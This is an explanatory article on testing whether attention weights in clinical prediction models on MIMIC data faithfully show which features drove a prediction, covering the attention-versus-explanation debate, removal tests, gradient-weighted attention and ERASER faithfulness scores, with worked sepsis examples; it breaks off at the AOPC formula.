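# Testing attention-based explanations in medical prediction models: feature removal, model comparison, expert review and single-patient examples

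## What is an attention-based explanation of a medical prediction?

A medical prediction model uses data about a patient to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Many models that researchers have built since the mid-2010s are neural networks with a component called attention, which gives each part of the patient's record a numerical weight before combining the parts. An attention-based explanation presents those weights, or scores computed from them, as the reasons for the prediction.

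Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its largest attention weight is on blood lactate, which tends to rise as sepsis worsens, so a screen beside the prediction shows lactate in the darkest colour. Most clinicians would conclude that the model rated the risk high because of the lactate. They may be right, but because of how the model works, the weight alone doesn't establish this.

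### The record as input

Much of the research uses one family of public datasets, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III came out in 2015 with over 40,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which covers 2008 to 2019. Version 2.2 has 73,181 intensive-care stays, and the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of them. Version 3.0 has 94,458 stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the dataset in conversation with a language model. A record contains diagnosis codes (standard labels that trained staff assign for billing, up to 39 per admission), laboratory values, vital signs, medication orders and free text such as discharge summaries.

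Predicting in-hospital mortality is a typical task. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) uses MIMIC-III to build a version in which the model receives the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay and estimates the probability that the patient dies before discharge. Of the 21,139 stays, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. Staff measure the 17 clinical variables at irregular times, so the software first converts the measurements to a regular grid. It keeps the last measurement in each interval. If an interval has no measurement, the software carries the previous value forward, or inserts a preset "normal" value if there is no previous one. For each variable, it also adds a yes/no marker showing whether the value was actually measured. This produces 76 numbers at each of 48 time steps, or 3,648 per patient.

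In a model with this kind of input, a highlight on "lactate" could refer to a measured value, a filler value, or the marker that someone ordered the test.

Researchers usually grade the predictions with two numbers, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises the trade-off, over all alarm thresholds, between precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) and recall (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags). AUPRC depends on how common the event is (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

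A model's AUROC and AUPRC can differ sharply. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, trained a model on MIMIC-IV that scored 0.96 on AUROC and 0.69 on AUPRC for mortality, but 0.86 and 0.08 for diabetic ketoacidosis, which was much rarer in their data. Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare events, though McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed that it is not generally the better measure for them. Neither metric measures whether an explanation is correct.

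### How attention turns inputs into weights

Attention came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the network keep one vector per word and draw on them selectively. Long patient histories, most of them irrelevant to any one outcome, pose a similar problem, and Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, give the standard clinical form of the mechanism:

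1. An encoder turns each of the $T$ inputs (a word in a note, a visit, an hour of measurements) into a vector $h_t$.
2. A scoring function $\phi$ gives each vector a single number, $e_t = \phi(h_t)$. A common choice is a small network, $\phi(h_t) = u^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + b_1)$, whose parameters $u$, $W_1$ and $b_1$ the model learns along with everything else.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1: $$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(e_s)}$$
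4. The model adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights: $h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$.
5. A final layer converts that sum into a probability, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\theta$ is another set of learned parameters and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If a model gives lactate a score of 2, heart rate 1 and sodium 0, softmax converts these scores into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

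The training data don't include correct attention weights, so training adjusts the scoring function only to improve the predictions. The weights also have no sign. Lactate with a weight of 0.67 could raise or lower the predicted risk, because the direction depends on $h_t$ and $\theta$. In addition, $h_t$ often combines information from several inputs. In the translation network, each word's vector carried information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the neighbouring words. A clinical encoder of the same type does the same with measurements, so the weight at lactate's position applies to a vector that also carries information about other measurements. Much of the dispute over whether attention weights show influence starts from these facts.

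### From weights to a ranked list or a heatmap

Researchers display the weights as a sorted list or as colours. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, shaded each cell by its weight, and found that the pattern matched their intuition about which words translated which. For clinical notes, researchers usually shade the heavily weighted words in the text itself.

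*Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example for tables of measurements. Its heart-failure model predicted readmission within a year from 105 features of 736 patients. The model is simpler than the general recipe because it multiplies each feature directly by its weight and passes the result to the rest of the network. The heatmap has a row for each of 50 randomly selected patients and a column for each feature. The ranked list for one patient begins with NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) at 0.114, followed by sodium at 0.035 and coronary heart disease at 0.028. The weight on NT-proBNP is about twelve times the 0.0095 that each feature would have if all were weighted equally.

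Chen and colleagues call these numbers the "contribution" of each feature. They use raw attention, which means they read the weights directly as importance scores, with no correction. This calls for some care, because in their results NT-proBNP was among the ten features with the most weight for all 736 patients, including the 275 who did not come back to hospital. Its high rank therefore cannot by itself explain why one patient's risk is higher than another's. Some later methods correct the weights before displaying them. Gradient-weighted attention, which Fan and colleagues include in their comparison, multiplies each weight by how strongly the output responds to it and then combines the results into importance scores.

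### RETAIN

The use of attention as an explanation in medicine owes a good deal to RETAIN, a model that Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed for records made up of successive visits. They wanted the accuracy of a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, without the blending of inputs that makes such a network hard to interpret. They therefore used recurrent networks only to compute weights. A linear step first turns each visit $j$ into a vector $v_j = W_{emb}x_j$, where $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears in the visit and 0 if not. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest to produce the weights.

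One network produces a single number per visit, $\alpha_j$, through softmax. The other produces a vector per visit, $\beta_j$, whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and scale the separate coordinates of $v_j$. The model sums the products, $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$ (the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry), and predicts from $c$ with output weights $W$. Since every step after the weighting is linear until the final squeeze into a probability, the sum comes apart into one term per code:

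$$\omega(x_{j,k}) = \alpha_j \, W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}$$

Here $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the vector for code $k$. The contribution includes more than the attention weight $\alpha_j$, which is the same for all codes from one visit. Choi and colleagues state that $\alpha$ alone shows which visit was influential but not why. The other factors distinguish the codes within a visit and give each contribution a sign, which a softmax weight cannot do because it is never negative. When Choi and colleagues added two heart-rhythm and anticoagulant drug groups to one patient's record, those codes received negative contributions and the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 24.7% to 21.7%.

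The formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, but the two networks compute these weights from the record, so deleting a code would change them too. As a result, although the contributions add up exactly to the model's score before it is converted to a probability (apart from a constant), no single contribution equals the change in that score from removing the code.

RETAIN reached an AUROC of 0.8705 on a heart-failure task with 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression, so its design did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The paper's evidence for interpretability is one patient from the test set. The patient's old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and recent heart diagnoses contributed a lot, "as expected" according to the paper.

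### The usual comparison methods

Most comparisons also include two other methods of attribution, which means assigning each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced one of them, SHAP. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

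Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the patient's input $x$ and accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output $F$ responds to each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + a(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which makes them depend on the choice of baseline.

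Neither method needs the model to have attention, but both take more computing time. Part of attention's appeal is that the model already produces the weights when it makes a prediction, whereas Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP would need 300 hours to explain their 137,778 mortality predictions. Neither method is a gold standard. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid expensive tests such as brain scans from a dementia model and filled the gaps in five different ways. With all five, Shapley scores of the SHAP type assigned the hidden tests between 12% and 23% of the total credit on average.

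### Four claims in the word "interpretable"

If the sepsis model highlights lactate and its developers call it interpretable, they may mean that the model relied on lactate. This is a claim about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Evidence for faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which inputs mattered more than others. If the claim is right, erasing the top-ranked inputs should change the prediction, and erasing the bottom-ranked ones should not. Removal tests measure these changes.

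Calling lactate an explanation may instead mean that it makes sense to a doctor. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility, and lactate is a highly plausible explanation for a sepsis prediction. But doctors expect lactate to matter because of what they know about sepsis, regardless of what the model computed. Suppose the model had learned, from yes/no markers showing which tests were ordered, that doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, and that it used the order but ignored the result. "Lactate" would still be highlighted, and the doctor would wrongly think the model had used the result.

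Asking clinicians to judge highlights therefore tests plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot test faithfulness at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human-made answer keys, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They worry most about someone acting on an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. Their example is a judge using a prediction of reoffending, and a doctor choosing a treatment faces much the same risk.

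A third claim concerns stability, or how much the explanation stays the same when developers retrain the model or change it without affecting its accuracy. If a second training run predicts deaths equally well but highlights creatinine (a marker of kidney function) where the first highlighted lactate, a hospital has reason to hesitate before relying on the explanation. Stability can be tested by retraining or replacing the model and comparing the lists of highlighted measurements. Different lists could both be faithful, because two equally accurate models can work differently. Jacovi and Goldberg note that inferring unfaithfulness from changed highlights assumes that models making the same predictions must be using the same reasoning, and they report this assumption without defending it.

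Finally, an explanation is useful if seeing it improves a clinician's decisions. The direct test is to compare decisions made with and without it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

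Attention-based models often escape this scrutiny because the attention weights are part of the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies the model and so loses something, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on evaluating explanations, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the substitutes they use rest on different assumptions.

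## Does high attention mean that a feature influenced the prediction?

High attention means that the model took a large share of a feature's vector into its sum. How far that moved the prediction depends on what the vector held. In the standard clinical model, the final layer works from the score

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t),$$

so each position contributes its weight $\alpha_t$ multiplied by $\theta \cdot h_t$. A heatmap of attention shows $\alpha_t$ and leaves out the rest.

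Suppose the sepsis model produces these numbers for one patient:

| Feature | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | $\theta \cdot h_t$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Heart rate | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sodium | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.47, which the final layer turns into a risk of about 62%. Heart rate supplies most of the score. Lactate would appear in the darkest colour, although it affects the score least of the three features. Sodium, in the palest colour, lowers the score by almost three times as much as lactate raises it, but the display doesn't show that sodium lowered the score because attention weights have no sign.

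Even the 0.6 may not reflect heart rate alone, because encoders mix their inputs. If the encoder is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, its memory may have carried a high lactate result to heart rate's position, in which case part of the 0.6 came from lactate. So a highlight can mislead because the weight differs from the contribution, or because the contribution comes from a different measurement than the one labeled.

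Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that clinical AI papers commonly treat attention weights as importance scores. Yet their review credits attention with "genuine interpretability" in a model of anaesthetic depth because its weights fell on the brain-wave frequencies that physiologists would expect. That match is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that those frequencies influenced the prediction, and the arithmetic above applies to this model too.

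### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and shifting attention to other words should change the output. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news, question answering and MIMIC discharge summaries. For one negative film review, the model's attention suggested that the word "waste" was responsible for the prediction. When they changed the weights to emphasize "was" instead, the output stayed at 0.01.

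Jain and colleagues then repeated the tests on clinical notes from the MIMIC-III hospital dataset and from the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their models predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, the presence of 25 acute-care conditions, and complications after hip and after knee surgery.

Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient using Kendall's τ, which measures how often the two put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. With an LSTM encoder, the average τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 depending on the task and outcome, which means (ignoring ties) that the two measures agreed on roughly 62% to 75% of pairs. They agreed much more often with the simplest encoder, which processes each word separately, where τ ranged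 from 0.55 to 0.89. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard, so we can't tell from a low τ which measure is wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weights directly. They shuffled each patient's weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own weights while leaving the output almost unchanged. With every encoder, the prediction changed little under either test in a clear majority of cases. For one MIMIC patient, the output moved only from 0.694 to 0.699 under adversarial weights.

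The sepsis example shows why such weights are easy to find. If lactate gets no attention, heart rate gets 0.494 and sodium gets 0.506, the score is still 0.47. Because the three weights only have to produce one number, many combinations give the same score, and a clinical note has thousands of weights to adjust.

Jain and colleagues added a test of their own. They fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes, which gives every word a fixed coefficient for how much it shifts the log odds of the outcome. They took the absolute values of these coefficients, passed them through softmax, and put the results into the trained LSTM in place of its attention weights. In another version, they trained the LSTM with these fixed weights from the start. The AUROC values were:

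| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned attention | Log-odds weights swapped in after training | Log-odds weights used in training | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
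| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Swapping the attention weights after training lowered AUROC by at most 5 points and slightly improved the knee predictions, even though the new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. AUPRC fell more, from 0.47 to 0.41 for death and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. "Little loss of accuracy" therefore describes the AUROC results fairly but understates the drop in AUPRC.

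The best evidence on the other side is in the same table. Removing attention lowered the LSTM's AUROC by 8 to 13 points, about 10 on average, so attention clearly helped these models. But an LSTM trained with the log-odds weights recovered nearly all of that loss. It seems that the network needed some way to give informative words more weight in a long note, and that the weights it learned were one of several ways to do so. Logistic regression also did about as well as the LSTM with attention, and its coefficients can be interpreted directly.

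Jain and Wallace describe one medical task as an exception to the rule. Their model judged from a discharge summary whether the patient had a billing code for diabetes. When the model's answer was yes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the adversarial search could change the weights much less without altering the prediction. They suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the model attends to other words. A negative summary has no such words, so the attention can be almost anywhere with little effect on the prediction. This exception is important for medicine because many medical tasks consist of finding a few decisive mentions in a long record.

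### When is a different set of weights a rival explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention from the input, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each case, and nobody had shown that any single model would produce those weights across a whole dataset. In the sepsis example, weights of 0, 0.494 and 0.506 give the right score, but the model cannot compute them for this patient. They show that the final layer can produce that score from other weights, but they are not an alternative explanation of how the model reached it.

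Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both objections. They conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters. They also conceded that several explanations might be plausible, but in that case they wanted the model to highlight all of them.

The adversarial results also lacked a baseline for how much attention varies without adversarial training. Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied one by training eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. On the Diabetes task, attention for the negative cases already varied widely from seed to seed, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. But this variation also counts against attention as an explanation, because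 highlights that depend on the seed are unstable.

To make a fair rival, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model $a$ against the original model $b$, minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions (for a yes/no task, the difference in probability), KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. On the Diabetes dataset, one such rival matched the original's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.409, out of a maximum of 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of their datasets, though considerably less easy than the case-by-case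 method had suggested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested how useful the adversarial weights were. They made a simpler network, which reads each word without its neighbours, use weights from another model. On Diabetes, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights evidently carry information about which words matter for diabetes. The comparison with the adversarial weights is less clear, because they came from a more extreme adversary whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. On a second MIMIC task, telling chronic from acute anaemia, adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). They attribute this to the high share of positive cases and to an adversary that had stayed closer to the original.

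The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from those weights. They also showed that learned attention is far from arbitrary. A clinician cannot use either result to determine whether the top-ranked word influenced the prediction for a particular patient.

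The choice of task also affects how much these experiments can show. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that forcing equal weights barely affected accuracy on two news datasets, so shuffling the weights there is a weak test of attention in models whose accuracy depends on it. On the Diabetes dataset, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) similarly argues that the debate has focused mostly on text classification, while attention matters much more in tasks such as translation.

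### Setting the top weights to zero

A more direct experiment removes the attention from the items that the heatmap highlights. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen weights to zero in models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 again, because otherwise the summed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Then they ran the final layer again and checked whether the model's answer changed.

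Removing the most attended item usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention reflects influence on the prediction. But the effect was often tiny. In Serrano and Smith's main models, which attend to whole sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept the same classification whether they removed the most attended sentence or a random one. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

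They therefore also removed items one after another until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by gradient (how strongly the output responds to each weight), and a ranking by gradient times attention. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. When they took the encoder away, so that each vector held only its own word, far fewer removals changed the answer, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' result for their simplest encoder. The encoder mixes information between words, which seems to explain a good part of attention's poor results.

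The model in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) avoids much of that mixing because it computes the vector for each variable from that variable alone, so a weight on bicarbonate does refer to bicarbonate. It forecasts the next values of vital signs and laboratory tests from each variable's latest measurement, its recent slope and the time since staff last measured it. To test faithfulness, Joshi and Hauskrecht followed Serrano and Smith's procedure on Physionet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables. For every forecast, they zeroed either the three most attended or the three least attended variables, rescaled the rest, and measured the change in mean squared error.

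Removing the three features with the highest attention raised the error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), roughly eighteen times the model's normal error of about 0.0023 on this dataset. Removing the three with the lowest attention reduced the error by about 0.00001. The effect varied widely between targets. The error for oxygen saturation grew more than a hundredfold, while the error for troponin I (a marker of heart damage) grew by 19%. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the attention weights are faithful.

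The result does show that this model depends on where its attention goes. As a test of the ranking it is weaker, because zeroing and rescaling favours high weights almost by construction. If $s$ is the original score and $v_k = \theta \cdot h_k$, removing feature $k$ changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(s - v_k).$$

The fraction in front is 2.33 for a weight of 0.7 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1. In the sepsis example, removing lactate raises the score by 0.86, removing heart rate lowers it by 0.63, and removing sodium raises it by 0.27. Lactate now looks like the most influential feature, although it contributed only 0.07. Most of the 0.86 comes from redistributing lactate's share of the attention to heart rate and sodium, whose vectors have much larger values.

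The same thing happens in real networks. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image models in which some positions receive a disproportionate share of attention. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when the model has nothing useful to add at some step, and the model can learn to direct it to a position whose vector is close to zero. Setting such a vector to exactly zero changed almost nothing, but removing the attention to it substantially changed the model's internal representations. An experimenter who ran only the second test might think that the position held important information.

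CVTA's attention is often very concentrated. In one forecast of high creatinine, the top three variables hold 91% of the weight, while the eighth holds less than 1%. Removing the top three redistributes nearly all the attention and removing the bottom three redistributes almost none, so a large gap between the two results was likely from the start. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not report a random baseline or a competing ranking. Serrano and Smith had both, and the gradient ranking exposed the weakness of attention in their models. CVTA's test also measures changes in error, whereas faithfulness concerns changes in the prediction.

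### Editing weights and editing inputs

In CVTA, a variable can still influence its own forecast after its attention weight is set to zero. The model starts each forecast from the variable's last measured value and uses attention only to compute a correction. In the creatinine example, the last value was 8.89 mg/dL and the forecast was 9.34, so the correction was 0.45. Creatinine has 84% of the attention, and setting its weight to zero would change the correction but not the starting value of 8.89. Deleting the measurement from the record would remove it from both the starting value and the correction.

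Editing the attention weights while keeping the encoder's output vectors fixed tests whether the prediction depends on the weights shown in the heatmap. Editing the inputs cannot test this. If deleting lactate from the record changes the predicted risk, lactate may have influenced the prediction through its own attention weight, through a neighbouring position whose vector contained information about the result, or through a path that bypasses attention. Deleting an input also changes the attention weights, as it does in RETAIN.

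Only editing the input can show that the model used a measurement. In an LSTM that spreads information about lactate across many positions, zeroing the attention weight at lactate's own position may leave the prediction unchanged, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model did not use lactate. Clinicians usually want to know about the measurement itself, so editing the input is more relevant to them. The main difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the deleted value.

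Both kinds of edit are imperfect. *The elephant in the interpretability room* cites an argument that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while holding every other variable in the network constant. That seems too strict, since an experimenter can fix everything before the attention layer and let the later layers respond. But those responses may hide the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers disabled attention components and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied between inputs. The measured change then depends on both the importance of the disabled component and the amount of compensation, so a small change is weak evidence that a feature was unimportant.

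As of 2026, there is little support for treating raw attention weights as a measure of a feature's influence without further testing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the debate, calls the weights insufficient evidence of causal importance, and recommends intervening on the model. The other option is to correct the weights before presenting them.

### Gradient-weighted attention

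The main correction adds the missing factor. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, worked on transformers, networks that stack many layers of attention and run several sets of weights, called heads, side by side in each layer. They objected that attention weights reflect only how well positions match each other and ignore the content that the model then passes along. Their first method traced relevance backwards through every layer and combined it with gradients. A simpler version followed in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, and for a model that takes in a single patient record it works like this:

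1. Run the model and store the attention matrix $A$ for every head in every layer. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$.
2. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for death, and compute its gradient with respect to each weight, $\nabla A$.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads: $$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\right]$$
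4. Start a relevance matrix $R$ as the identity matrix, which says that each position contains only its own information. Go through the layers from the input upwards and update it each time: $$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$
5. Transformers that classify usually have an extra position that gathers information for the final decision. Its row in $R$ gives one importance score for each input.

In the sepsis example, the gradient of the score with respect to each weight is $\theta \cdot h_t$, or 0.1, 3 and −2. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.07, 0.6 and −0.2, which match the contributions in the table, so heart rate now correctly ranks first.

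Step 4 accounts for mixing. Suppose that in the first layer, heart rate's position draws on lactate with a corrected weight of 0.5, and in the second layer, the summary position draws on heart rate with a corrected weight of 0.4. The update then credits lactate with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for this indirect route, on top of any direct contribution. A heatmap of the last layer alone would assign that 0.2 to heart rate.

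Step 3 changes sodium's −0.2 to zero, so the display would show sodium as irrelevant even though it lowered the score by more than lactate raised it. Chefer and colleagues drop negative products deliberately, to show what supports the chosen output. A clinician who also wants to know what reduced the risk would need a second explanation, computed for survival.

The other approximations are less obvious. A gradient describes the response to a very small change in a weight, but removing a feature is a large change. The simpler method also follows information only through the attention layers, although transformers process each position in other layers too. The scores are exact for a model with one layer and a linear output, as in the sepsis example, but they are estimates for a deep clinical model.

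Researchers have since produced several variants, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists three that combine attention with gradients in slightly different ways. We cannot tell from the formulas alone which is most faithful in a given model. Fan and colleagues compared the method of Chefer and colleagues with SHAP, integrated gradients and others on MIMIC-IV by deleting the features each one ranked highest. The method of Chefer and colleagues performed best in most of their comparisons.

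## How do removal tests measure whether highlighted features matter?

Fan and colleagues used a removal test in their comparison. The test edits the patient's record, not the attention weights, so it measures whether the model used a feature, through attention or any other part of the model.

### The procedure

A removal test usually goes like this:

1. Run the trained model on a patient's full record and note the predicted probability.
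2. Compute the explanation and rank the features by their importance scores.
3. Remove the top $k$ features, either by deleting them or by putting a neutral value in their place, and run the same model again without retraining it.
4. Record how far the probability falls.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several values of $k$.
6. Remove the same numbers of randomly chosen features, over several draws, to get a random baseline.
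7. Do all of this for many patients and average the results.

The experimenter has to decide what counts as a feature. A patient in intensive care may have six lactate results in 48 hours. Deleting the highest result leaves the model with the other five, while deleting lactate as a variable removes all six. The two tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same heatmap.

SHAP and integrated gradients give negative scores to features that lower the prediction. If the experimenter ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, the top three may include a normal blood pressure that was keeping the predicted risk down. Removing it raises the predicted risk and cancels part of the fall from removing the other two. Ranking from the most positive score to the most negative avoids this, but it isn't possible with raw attention because attention weights have no sign.

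### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that researchers now commonly use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the highlighted features, $x \setminus r$ the input without them, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to class $j$, the class it originally predicted. Then

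$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's predicted probability when the highlighted features are removed, so an explanation with a larger value counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted features are kept, so a smaller value is better, although the name can suggest the opposite.

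Suppose the sepsis model gives a patient an 80% risk of death and the explanation highlights three features:

| Input to the model | Predicted risk | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.80 | |
| Without the top three features | 0.35 | 0.45 (comprehensiveness) |
| With only the top three features | 0.74 | 0.06 (sufficiency) |
| Without three random features, on average | 0.76 | 0.04 (random baseline) |

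Removing an arbitrary three features from this record would lower the predicted risk by about 0.04. Removing the highlighted three lowers it by 0.45, so the ranking accounts for the other 0.41. For this patient and this model, that is good evidence that the highlighted features mattered as a group. It doesn't show that each of the three mattered or that they are ranked in the right order.

The sufficiency of 0.06 is harder to judge because the table has no random baseline for it. If three random features alone had produced a risk of 0.75, then 0.74 would be unimpressive.

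Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the features that supposedly explained its prediction.

The subscript $j$ matters a lot in medicine because most patients don't have the event. If the model gives a patient a 10% risk of death, its predicted class is survival, with a probability of 0.90, and the test as DeYoung and colleagues define it tracks that probability. An experimenter who tracked the risk of death instead could never record a fall of more than 0.10 for this patient, however good the explanation was. The average score across a hospital's patients, most of whom survive, would then look poor for reasons unrelated to the highlights.

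### The area over the perturbation curve

The result also depends on $k$. An explanation might do well at three features and badly at ten, and a researcher who reports one value of $k$ could choose the flattering one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore borrowed a summary from tests of image classifiers, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the falls:

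$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

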